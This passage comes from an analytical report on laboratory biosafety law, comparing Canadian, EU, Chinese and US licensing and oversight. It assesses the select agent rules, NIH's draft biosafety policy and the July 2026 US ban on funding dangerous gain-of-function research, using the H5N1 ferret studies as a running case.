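| Anthrax bacterium (regulated) | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus (regulated) | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Under the rules, more papers on the two regulated pathogens, anthrax and Ebola, appeared each year than before, and new scientists entered the field, although many did not stay. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. News outlets interpreted the same study differently. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reported that the rules had not stifled research but had made it more costly, while The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* was more negative.

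The rules probably explain only part of the extra cost. Research on *Klebsiella*, which the rules did not cover, also became about 1.5 times as expensive, and allowing for that reduces the increases to about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. Funding also rose sharply after the 2001 attacks, and a sudden rush of money may buy fewer papers per dollar. Morse adds that the study did not consider whether researchers had turned to more expensive work, such as animal experiments in high containment. His objection is sound, although he is not a neutral judge. He worked at the CDC, which helps to run the programme, and co-chaired the committee that designed its original framework.

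Researchers have mixed views on regulation. In surveys in 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of those working with select agents said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and over 20 percent said the rules affected their collaborations. In a later survey, 93 percent agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens.

Even a 1.5-fold increase is a serious burden, and some of it falls on people trying to develop treatments. That is a good reason to keep the list short, but a weaker objection to regulating dangerous research at all, because most useful biology involves no listed pathogen.

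### Vague rules, flight abroad and empty compliance

It is hard to define which research a rule covers. A term as broad as "dual-use research" leaves scientists unsure whether their work is included. Many of the researchers in the later survey worried that breaking a rule by accident would damage their careers. A list of pathogens is clearer but goes out of date. US officials added the SARS virus only in 2013, nine years after the Beijing infections. A list can also group very different dangers together. For years the same controls applied to every select agent, until officials chose 13 for stricter security after a presidential order in 2010. The US policy of July 2026 involves the same trade-off between breadth and clarity.

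Strict rules in one country may also drive work to another. Wilson gives the example of Richard Seed, an American physicist who threatened to clone a human being in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. That was only a threat, however, and Dias and colleagues found that more institutions took part in select agent research after the laws than before. High-containment laboratories are expensive to build and scientists depend on national funders, so most would find it hard to leave. Relocation is a bigger worry for work that needs little money or equipment.

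Wilson concludes that only a global treaty would be adequate. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Lerner, 2018) opposes global governance of catastrophic risks, arguing that it encourages groupthink, gives up the benefits of decentralisation and is less accountable than national government. This is a good argument against letting one world body decide which experiments are worthwhile, but a much weaker one against a common minimum standard of safety. Countries can learn from one another's regulatory mistakes only if they survive them, and a pandemic that starts in one country will spread to others.

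Regulators should worry most that scientists will follow the rules without making anyone safer. From 2004 to 2010, US laboratories filed 727 reports of possible losses or releases of select agents, and none of theft. Investigators confirmed only one loss, of a fungus that a shipping company had probably destroyed by accident. The rules may have prevented some thefts, but nobody knows how many. Background checks and inventories do little to prevent the procedural errors that cause most laboratory infections. They also cannot stop someone with microbiological training from isolating a pathogen from nature, which Morse notes is possible for many select agents.

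The anthrax in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, which suggests that the greater danger may be someone who already has access. This is a reason to choose rules carefully rather than do without them. In the later survey, researchers rated the background check the most effective part of the system.

### The precautionary principle

Wilson wanted to base his proposed treaty on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may or must act against a serious danger before science has confirmed it. The principle has at least twenty definitions, by one count. The UN climate convention uses a weak version, which says governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. World trade rules let a country restrict some imports on health grounds while the evidence is insufficient. The treaty on trade in endangered species is stricter and requires governments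 to act in the best interest of the species when in doubt.

Wilson favoured a similarly binding duty for dangerous technologies. A body of experts would decide whether there were "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology. If they found such grounds, anyone who wanted to keep developing it could be required to rebut them.

Critics, most prominently the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, object that a strict version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, so it gives a clear answer only to people who ignore some of the dangers. Suppose a team wants to alter a bird flu virus to help design a vaccine. The principle forbids the experiment because it might start a pandemic. But it also forbids stopping the experiment, because a natural pandemic might kill more people without the vaccine.

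A related worry is that any action has some tiny chance of causing a disaster, so a rule that takes tiny chances seriously would prohibit everything. Ord and colleagues reply with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can describe how dropping it would destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the same worry about AI by arguing that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Neither reply justifies the strict principle in the bird flu case, where both acting and not acting could plausibly lead to disaster.

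Wilson's proposal contains a better answer. When nobody can work out the probability of a catastrophe, he suggested requiring precautions against the worst case if they cost little and do not take money from other crucial needs. This principle strongly supports airtight cabinets, training and independent review, which make an accident less likely while still letting the team look for its vaccine. It cannot settle whether the experiment should go ahead. To decide that, a regulator has to estimate how much the altered virus would help with the vaccine, and whether a safer experiment could provide the same information.

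## How do national laws license and inspect biological laboratories?

Canada requires a licence from almost anyone who works with a dangerous human pathogen, whoever pays for the work. The European Union mainly requires employers to notify an authority before they start, and requires the authority's consent only for riskier work with genetically modified microbes. The United States registers laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens and makes most of its other safety rules conditions of research grants. A private company that wanted to alter bird flu would face controls in all three places, because the American list includes the bird flu strains deadliest to poultry. If the company switched to an unlisted virus, the Canadian and European controls would still apply, but most of the American ones would not.

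### Canada: a licence for everyone

Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) has, since December 2015, required a licence for anyone who possesses, makes, stores, transfers or disposes of a human pathogen in Risk Group 2 or above, a range that includes *Salmonella* and Ebola. The Act covers any pathogen that fits the description of one of these groups, even if it is not on a list. A newly engineered virus can therefore be covered immediately, without the kind of delay that kept the SARS virus off the American list until 2013. Even a team that makes a pathogen by accident must report it at once, then destroy it or send it to a licensed laboratory.

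Before work starts, the Minister of Health must be satisfied that it poses "no undue risk" to the public. The applicant must name a qualified biological safety officer who lives in Canada. The licence specifies the building, the pathogens or risk groups, the permitted activities and any conditions. Staff need a government security clearance to enter the rooms that hold the most dangerous pathogens, unless someone with clearance escorts them. However, the licence covers a facility and its pathogens rather than each experiment. Officials would know that the bird flu company had the virus, but they would learn about the added gene only if a regulation or a licence condition required the company to tell them.

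Inspectors may enter any place at a reasonable time if they have grounds to believe regulated work goes on there. They can take samples, seize equipment and copy computer files, and need a warrant only to enter a home without the occupant's consent. If a laboratory ignores an order to fix a fault, the inspector can have the work done and send it the bill. The minister can also suspend a licence. Normally the laboratory can argue its case first and ask a panel of three experts to review the decision, but in an emergency a spoken order takes effect immediately.

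The licence holder must tell the minister without delay about any suspected release, infection or missing pathogen. People have one less reason to hide such incidents because prosecutors cannot use a report against the person who made it, unless that person lied or showed reckless disregard for other people's safety.

An ordinary breach involving a Risk Group 2 pathogen carries a fine of up to C$250,000, six months in prison, or both. For more dangerous pathogens, the maximum is C$1 million and five years. Anyone who endangers the public by failing to take reasonable precautions can go to prison for five years, or ten if they were reckless, even if nobody falls ill. Deliberately releasing a pathogen in a way likely to kill someone carries a life sentence.

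Criminal prosecution is a clumsy way to deal with minor failings such as a late form. In March 2026, Canada passed amendments that allow administrative fines of up to C$250,000 against organisations for failings such as not reporting an incident. These fines are not yet in force, and neither is a new duty to disclose foreign funding when applying to work with the most dangerous pathogens.

The Public Health Agency of Canada's *PHAC Biosecurity Program Annual Report 2018–2019* counted 986 licences, of which 916 were for Risk Group 2 and only two for Risk Group 4. Most of the paperwork therefore concerns moderate risks. The burden it places on laboratories is unclear. When a member of parliament asked whether the government had assessed the effect of the 2026 amendments on universities, hospitals and public research centres, the deputy health minister replied that it had not, according to a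 transcript on openparliament.ca.

### Europe and China

The EU's contained-use directive covers only modified microbes. For unmodified tuberculosis bacteria, the main EU law is Directive 2000/54/EC, which protects workers from biological agents. An employer must assess the risks and notify the national authority at least 30 days before first using an agent in groups 2 to 4, but does not need its permission. The employer must also apply minimum containment measures, offer staff vaccines where effective ones exist, and keep a list of workers exposed to agents in groups 3 and 4, the most dangerous. It must promptly report any accident that may have released an agent capable of causing severe illness.

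Both directives apply to private firms, but the second applies only when there is a worker to protect. Someone who grows an unmodified pathogen alone in a garage has no employer, so only national law can regulate them. Germany's Infection Protection Act does so by generally requiring a permit to work with pathogens.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, is stricter as written. Every pathogen laboratory needs official approval or registration, and private individuals may not set one up. BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories also need approval from a provincial or national authority for experiments with highly dangerous microbes, and must report on the work. This approval applies to the experiment itself, unlike a Canadian licence.

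### The United States: a list and a grant condition

For listed pathogens, the US select agent regulations are about as demanding as Canada's Act. A laboratory must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, which inspects it, and the FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access to the pathogens. The laboratory must write safety, security and emergency plans, keep an inventory, and immediately report any theft, loss or release. A private company has the same duties as a university. But most pathogens are not on the list, including the tuberculosis bacterium, which normally requires BSL-3.

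The main rules for other pathogens come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research. Its *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* grew out of the 1976 guidelines that followed the Asilomar conference. An institution that takes NIH money for this kind of research must follow them in all such research, including projects that a company or charity funds.

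Each institution must have an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) of at least five people, two of whom have no other connection with it. A university scientist who wants to insert a gene into an influenza virus must register the experiment with the committee, which assesses the risk, sets the containment level and must approve the work before she begins. A few kinds of experiment also need NIH's approval. She can start some low-risk work as soon as she notifies the committee, and many routine experiments are exempt.

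NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires that NIH be told immediately of any accident in a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory that may have exposed someone. Other significant accidents and violations must usually be reported within 30 days. Biosafety committees must also post the minutes of meetings held since June 2025 on a public website. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its grants, but the NIH Guidelines carry no fines or prison terms.

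The weakness of this system is that the committee belongs to the institution whose research it judges, and the institution wants the grant. Two outside members reduce this conflict of interest but do not remove it. However, one advantage of a local committee over a distant regulator is that its members know the building and the people who work there.

### What would the draft NIH policy change?

In August 2026, NIH published a draft policy to replace the Guidelines (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The main differences below come mostly from NIH's comparison (2026).

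| | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, including in plants | Laboratory work that may endanger human health and involves pathogens, toxins, prions or modified organisms other than plants |
| Low-risk work | Individual members cannot approve research for the committee | One or more members can approve certain classes of work |
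| Lowering containment | NIH must approve | NIH approves first requests for Risk Groups 3 and 4; the committee decides on Risk Group 2 and on repeat cases |
| Institution's paperwork | Register the committee and update NIH every year | Obtain NIH's approval of a written assurance, valid for four years |
| Accident reports | Available through freedom-of-information requests | On the institution's public website |

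The wider scope is the most valuable change, because the current Guidelines do not cover unmodified pathogens, the kind that escaped at Sverdlovsk, Beijing, Pirbright and Lanzhou. It also means that the lighter procedure for low-risk work would add oversight in some cases. The Guidelines currently require no review of research on unmodified *Salmonella*, which caused half the laboratory infections that Blacksell and colleagues found worldwide. The draft would require approval, which a single committee member could give. For modified organisms in Risk Group 1, however, the draft would relax the existing rules.

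According to CITI Program (2026), which trains research staff, committees would have the added duties of making their own risk assessments and monitoring projects after approving them. Approval would last no more than three years. Work with a new pathogen that has no established risk group could require permission from both the committee and NIH. Any institution doing BSL-3 or BSL-4 work would need a biological safety officer.

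The draft is stricter about some accidents and more lenient about others. Institutions would have 24 hours to notify NIH of serious incidents, such as a possible infection or a release that might endanger the community. But if a BSL-2 accident needed only basic first aid, the institution would generally post it on its website and not report it to NIH. Currently, any clear exposure at that level requires immediate notice.

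Publishing every report should make accidents harder to hide, but may also discourage staff from reporting them. NIH's partial answer is a national data centre that would accept voluntary, confidential reports of near misses. NIH would not use these reports for enforcement if nothing had escaped and nobody had been infected. Canada similarly protects people who report accidents.

CITI Program considers the draft's reach beyond NIH-funded projects one of its most consequential features. The Guidelines already cover privately funded genetic work at institutions that receive NIH money for such research. The draft would extend coverage to other dangerous materials and to institutions that receive NIH money for any purpose, but not to companies that receive none.

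The campaign group Biosafety Now asked for a policy that applied universally and for Congress to make it law, according to a meeting summary from NIH (2026). A funder cannot do either by itself, and the draft policy remains a condition of funding. NIH asked the public how it might encourage institutions it does not fund to comply voluntarily.

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so April 2027 at the earliest. The current Guidelines apply until the new policy takes effect.

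### Which private laboratories does each model miss?

| Model | Before work | During work | After an accident | Private laboratories it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Licence; security clearance for the most dangerous pathogens | Government inspections and access lists | Report releases, possible infections and losses | Those using only organisms below Risk Group 2 |
| European Union | Notification; consent for riskier modified microbes | Containment rules, health protection for staff, inspections | Report serious accidents | People working alone with unmodified pathogens, unless national law covers them |
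| US select agent rules | Registration and FBI checks | Government inspections and inventories | Report thefts, losses and releases | Those without listed pathogens |
| NIH Guidelines | Committee review for most non-exempt work | Oversight by the committee | Report significant accidents to NIH | Those at institutions without NIH money |

Lingenfelter (2026), in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*, asks whether "comparable biological risk" gets comparable oversight wherever it occurs. In the United States, it does not. A university that modifies an unlisted virus needs its committee's approval, but a company doing the same experiment may not need anyone's. The company still has a general duty to keep its workplace safe, and some cities have stricter rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has long required everyone doing recombinant DNA work there, including companies, to follow the NIH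 Guidelines. Elsewhere, the public depends on companies following the Guidelines voluntarily, as Berg believed they did in the 1970s.

Privately funded research can still fall under the NIH Guidelines if the American institution doing it receives NIH money for genetic research. In work published in 2018, scientists at a Canadian university used about $100,000 from an American biotechnology company to rebuild horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The Guidelines would have applied if the project had been done at an American university with such NIH funding, but not if the company had done it in its own building and taken no NIH money.

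Very few of the world's highest-containment laboratories are private. King's College London identified the owners of 66 existing or planned BSL-4 laboratories, and only two were private. Among 57 laboratories that described themselves as enhanced BSL-3, four were private. The American gap therefore mostly concerns company laboratories working at BSL-2 and ordinary BSL-3, whose number is unknown.

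### How do countries score?

The King's figures come from Global BioLabs, a project that tracks these laboratories and the laws that govern them. Its researchers started from earlier lists, searched websites and publications, contacted the laboratories and asked outside experts to check the results. By the start of 2023 they had found 69 BSL-4 laboratories in 27 countries, up from 59 in 23 countries in 2021. Fifty-one were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. About three-quarters of those with a known location were in towns or cities.

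The researchers also scored the 27 countries on 41 measures, such as whether the law requires training, incident reports or an inventory. They gave points for public laws and regulations but not for voluntary guidance. These are some of the scores from February 2023:

| Country | Biosafety (of 20) | Biosecurity (of 18) | Dual-use research (of 10) | Total (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 20 | 17 | 9 | 46 |
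| United States | 19 | 18 | 5 | 42 |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 17 | 5 | 40 |
| France | 19 | 18 | 1 | 38 |
| China | 18 | 15 | 0 | 33 |
| Germany | 19 | 9 | 4 | 32 |
| India | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Germany and France have the same biosafety score, but Germany's biosecurity score is half of France's. One would expect this difference if EU law sets common rules for protecting workers and leaves security largely to each country. India's low score is more worrying because the country had two BSL-4 laboratories and plans for four more.

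The scores are a poor guide to how much research a country regulates, because a country gets a point for having a rule, however many laboratories the rule leaves out. The United States scores only one point below Canada on biosafety, even though an American company can work on an unlisted pathogen without a licence and a Canadian company usually cannot. King's College London also warns that the scores do not measure whether governments enforce their laws or whether laboratories obey them.

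### Does licensing prevent accidents?

Inspectors in the EU have found problems such as laboratories doing work without notifying the authorities and using unsuitable rooms. These problems might have continued without inspections.

It is much harder to show that licensing reduces infections. El Jaouhari and colleagues described nine incidents that led to infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021. With 986 licences, that is roughly one such incident a year for every 650 licences. This rate is hard to compare with rates elsewhere because one licence can cover several laboratories. It is also probably too low. One aim of the March 2026 amendments was to "prevent underreporting of potentially dangerous incidents", according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada strengthens oversight and security* (2026).

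Laboratory infection rates in Canada before and after licensing are hard to compare. The duties to report laboratory infections and to hold a licence both took effect on 1 December 2015, so there are no equivalent figures for earlier years.

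## Which experiments on pathogens are restricted, and who decides?

US agencies may not fund an experiment that makes a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways if the result could do serious harm to society. The ban does not apply to companies that take no federal money. The scientist applying for funding first judges whether the experiment falls under the ban, and the funding agency makes the final decision. The ban dates from July 2026 and grew out of 15 years of argument over two experiments. It concerns which experiments the government will pay for, whereas facility licences and NIH's draft biosafety policy mostly concern how safely people work.

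### The ferret experiments

In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier led one in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the other. Flu researchers often use ferrets because their airways resemble ours. H5N1 sometimes infects people but rarely passes from one person to another, and the teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so easily.

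The dispute began in December 2011, when a US government advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that someone would need to repeat the work. The researchers replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, flu scientists voluntarily paused this kind of research from early 2012 until January 2013. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to an American journal. The board changed its mind after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

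Researchers had already made the altered viruses by the time the board saw the papers, so it could advise on who should learn the method but not on whether to make the viruses. Most later US policies were meant to have such decisions made before the experiment.

People still disagree about whether the knowledge was worth the risk. For *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the literature and interviewed eight experts. Seven said that research of this general kind had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. Seven knew of no outbreak that had definitely come from it, while one thought it had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt". Eight people are too few to settle the question, and GAO defined the research broadly enough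 to include work on vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals. Still, the even split on vaccines and treatments weakens any defense of the ferret work that rests mainly on its medical benefits.

### From a pause to a ban

The government's early rules relied on lists. Policies of 2012 and 2014 required funding agencies and universities to identify certain kinds of experiments with 15 named pathogens and toxins. In autumn 2014, after that year's accidents at the CDC, the government also stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible.

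The pause lasted until December 2017. A new framework then required a panel from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, to review any proposal likely to create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen before NIH could fund it. GAO reports that NIH had referred just four projects by July 2025. Researchers changed or dropped parts of three before HHS would fund them, and the fourth got no money. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, was therefore right that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments, but wrong that it let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. The weak point was that NIH, which wanted to fund the research, chose which proposals to send to the panel. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 listed agents. Most of them probably had nothing to do with making a pandemic virus, but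 outsiders had no way to check.

In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the older policies into one that covered more pathogens. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Marc Lipsitch, who co-wrote the 2014 estimate of the pandemic risk from such work, gave the new policy an A minus for being clearer and more specific. He was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. The funding agencies would still have decided which proposals needed the tougher review.

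The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but the office took more than fourteen months.

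Meanwhile, NIH had to apply the order without a detailed policy. On 18 June 2025 it gave institutions, including large universities, until 30 June to check all their projects (Elliott, 2025). NIH then paused 40 projects. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so few people consider it a likely cause of a sudden pandemic. Some of the other paused projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly. In a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology protested that the suspensions were delaying treatments and diagnostic tests (ASM, 2025).

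### What does the 2026 policy prohibit?

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It forbids agencies to fund dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF), which has to meet two tests. The research must aim at, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful
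2. disrupting helpful immunity to it, or making a vaccine against it less effective
3. making it resist useful drugs or other protective measures, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or rebuilding an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated

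The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system struggles to function, and trade losses in an important farm product. Damage to tourism, hunting or fishing can count when it adds to other harm.

The ban's scope depends mainly on the second test, because the seven outcomes cover a great deal of ordinary microbiology. A "biological agent" can be any microbe, or part of one, that can harm a living thing or spoil food. A student who studies how a mould on strawberries becomes resistant to a fungicide is probably dealing with outcome 3. Her research falls outside the ban only because nobody expects it to do much damage to society.

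Because the policy drops the old list, it covers a previously unknown virus as soon as someone discovers it. But scientists can no longer look up an organism to find out whether their work on it is restricted.

A separate category, "potential DGOF", covers research that "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes and in serious harm to society. Agencies may fund it after an outside review. Elsewhere, the policy explains "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgment of relevant experts, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy attaches no numbers to these three levels of risk (substantial, non-trivial and highly unlikely), so experts who agreed that a dangerous result had a one-in-twenty chance could still reasonably disagree about whether the government may fund the research.

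### The ferret study under the new rules

Suppose a university virologist wants NIH funding in 2027 to repeat the ferret study. Before she applies, she must decide whether the experiment is DGOF or potential DGOF and confirm her answer in writing. The experiment is meant to make a bird virus spread between mammals, so she is clearly seeking outcomes 4 and 5.

She then has to ask whether it could seriously harm society. Few reviewers would answer no, because the policy requires only that the research "could" have such consequences and counts dangerous information as a possible harm. She might still answer no if she believed Fouchier's figure of one spreading infection in 33 billion years. A footnote makes the policy less clear. Because some research will help to develop vaccines and treatments, people are supposed to weigh this benefit against the harm, but the footnote does not specify how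 large a benefit would have to be, or whether any benefit can exempt an experiment from the ban. The natural reading is still that NIH could not fund this experiment.

It is uncertain which rules apply when a researcher wants to test whether an unaltered H5N1 strain from a sick cow spreads between ferrets. H5N1 has spread among American dairy cattle, and the CDC had linked 41 human cases to dairy herds by December 2025. She is not trying to make the virus more dangerous, but flu viruses mutate as they multiply, and this one might adapt to ferrets on its own. Depending on how likely she thinks that is, the study could fall under the ban, need a review or need nothing special.

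If a scientist calls her project potential DGOF, she and her university's review committee write a first analysis of its risks and benefits before she applies for funding. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the project. The policy encourages universities to include local residents but does not require it. If NIH is interested in the project, the scientist and committee then write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must include changes to the experiment that ensure it will not become DGOF. The policy lets agencies fund potential DGOF research after review, yet it defines the plan as "not a plan on how to allow" such research.

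NIH passes the documents to a single review body that will serve all federal agencies. Its members will be officials and outside experts in fields including microbiology, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement. They should give a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days for urgent work on a declared emergency or national security. The body must publish its members' names and report on its recommendations every year.

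If NIH funds the study, the university committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan. If the work begins to look like DGOF, she must stop immediately and notify NIH, the committee and a designated university official within 24 hours.

She could also have decided at the start that the study needed no special review. NIH is supposed to catch such mistakes, and the review body may audit up to 25 percent of these negative statements each year. There is no minimum, so it could audit none and still comply with the policy. The penalties give scientists a stronger reason to be careful. She and her university could lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for new life-science money for up to five years. Funding terms must also make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times what a false claim cost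 it. Scientists could lose funding even for failing to recognise DGOF that nobody had expected.

No agency has ruled on the cases below, so the middle column is a reading of the policy.

| Experiment | Could a federal agency fund it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The 2011 ferret study, repeated | Almost certainly not | It aims to make the virus more transmissible |
| An unaltered cow strain tested in ferrets | Unclear | How likely the virus is to adapt |
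| Rebuilding the 1918 pandemic influenza virus | Almost certainly not | The virus is extinct and could cause a pandemic |
| Studying how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a drug | Unclear | Whether a treatable, slow-spreading disease could do enough harm |
| Designing a more transmissible virus on a computer and never making it | Yes, unless a "country or entity of concern" is involved | The ban covers physical work only |
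| The ferret study at a company with no federal money | It does not need to | The government has no funding to withhold |

### Does the review body decide?

Funding agencies set up the review body together, and each agency identifies the proposals that need a review. The body's "final recommendation" informs the agency's decision, but the policy does not oblige the agency to follow it. According to Huxiu, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer be able to grade their own homework, but that is an exaggeration.

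The change is still worth having. Under the 2017 framework, the reviewers came from the same department as NIH. An agency that ignored the body's advice would probably have to defend itself, because the body reports in public and the agencies must report on reviewed projects to the White House every year. But a scientist who wants a grant still makes the first judgement, and an agency that may want to award it makes the second. The body sees a proposal only if one of them flags it or an audit finds it.

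### Private money

According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all DGOF research in the United States would take "additional statutory action", meaning a law from Congress. Without one, the government can only attach conditions to its money. A university that receives federal life-science funding must check all its life-science research against the definitions. It must also report any privately funded DGOF research to its main federal funder every year, but it does not have to stop that research. The policy "strongly encourages" organisations without federal money to set up similar oversight, and warns that they may find it harder to get federal funds later if they don't. That warning puts little pressure on a company that has never wanted federal funds. The work doesn't always need a rich backer either, since the horsepox project cost $100,000.

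The select agent rules partly fill the gap because they are law and apply to companies. They require advance approval for a few "restricted experiments", such as making certain listed pathogens resistant to drugs. In 2021 HHS added some hybrids of the two SARS viruses to the list. But making a virus spread more easily is not in itself a restricted experiment. A company repeating the ferret study would have to register its laboratory and submit to inspections, but it probably would not need permission for the experiment itself.

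### Research on computers

The policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research, including the design of new forms of biological agent, unless the research involves a country, institution or person of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent.

Drawing the line here makes sense for preventing accidents, since a digital design cannot infect a technician. It makes less sense for preventing misuse, because a design for a more transmissible virus could help someone who wants a weapon, and the policy itself counts dangerous information as a possible harm to society. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the biosecurity advisory board was already discussing software that might identify how to make a pathogen spread faster. Two years later, an opinion piece summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health called for rules on the use of AI and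 other computational tools in designing toxins and microbes. The 2026 policy sets up a group of officials to monitor AI in biology but gives it no power to refuse a project.

Another option is to intervene when someone tries to turn a design into a real virus, which usually means ordering DNA. In June 2026 technology executives and scientists, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. They warned that AI might weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. Such a law would apply regardless of who paid for the research, but it would not stop a scientist from altering a virus she already has.

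### Mirror organisms

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism would be a microbe made from the opposite forms. Nobody is known to have built one. The fear is that immune systems, which recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, would fail to detect one, and that it could in theory threaten all other life.

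A footnote to outcome 1 of the policy adds that enhancing harm includes "creation of mirror organisms". Huxiu notes that no government has banned such work by law and that some scientists consider any ban premature. But a ban would be among the easier ones to defend, because the possible harm is extreme and perhaps irreversible, and few existing projects would have to close. The footnote does not mention single mirror-image molecules, which chemists study as possible drugs, so a laboratory could presumably keep making them as long as it was not working towards a whole organism.

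### Research abroad

The policy also bars agencies from funding any life-science research in a "country of concern" such as China, or by listed institutions and people outside the United States. An agency may fund potentially threatening research in other countries only after checking that local oversight meets American standards.

NIH can impose further limits through individual grants. In October 2026 it revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from searching for new viruses in wildlife, a restriction that researchers said was at odds with the network's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Collecting wild viruses is not one of the seven outcomes, but a funder can decline to pay for research even if it falls outside the definition of dangerous work.

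### Reactions

Lipsitch's criticism carries the most weight because he has argued for stricter controls for more than a decade. He thought the policy could turn out to be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), which summarises the report in *Science*. The policy's text supports this view, since an official who relied on the footnote about benefits might approve something close to the ferret study, while one who took the seven outcomes literally might stop a harmless study of drug resistance.

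Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, was harsher and thought the government meant to "put a chill" on all infectious disease research. There is little evidence of this motive in the policy, which explicitly allows work on vaccines and treatments. She also objected, more convincingly, that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, and that this is why they do it. A scientist can reasonably accept a duty to stop and report a surprising result, but a possible five-year loss of funding for failing to recognise one is harder to accept and might lead a cautious university to avoid whole subjects.

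ASM (2026) also said that the definitions were broad and that the line between DGOF and potential DGOF was ambiguous. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. Training would help with the procedural errors behind most laboratory infections, but whether anyone should make a virus that could cause a pandemic after a single error is a separate question.

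Another critic, the infection-prevention consultant Brenna Doran, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). A fair answer is that until now the agencies funding the research also decided which proposals were risky enough to show to outsiders.

The policy's supporters have mostly been officials. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, welcomed the first explicit prohibition of DGOF research and promised independent assessments. HHS urged other countries to end such work too. ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, claims in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with "a single,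 clear standard". The policy does set a single standard, but how clear it is will depend on the guidance that agencies write.

### What has the government issued so far?

Press accounts give different dates for the policy, partly because the White House released it on 28 July, eight days after the date on the document. *Science*, for example, gave 26 October as the deadline for the review body, which is 90 days after the release. Counting from 20 July, the deadlines are:

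| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 (90 days) | The review body |
| 17 November 2026 (120 days) | The list of entities of concern; guidance for research institutions |
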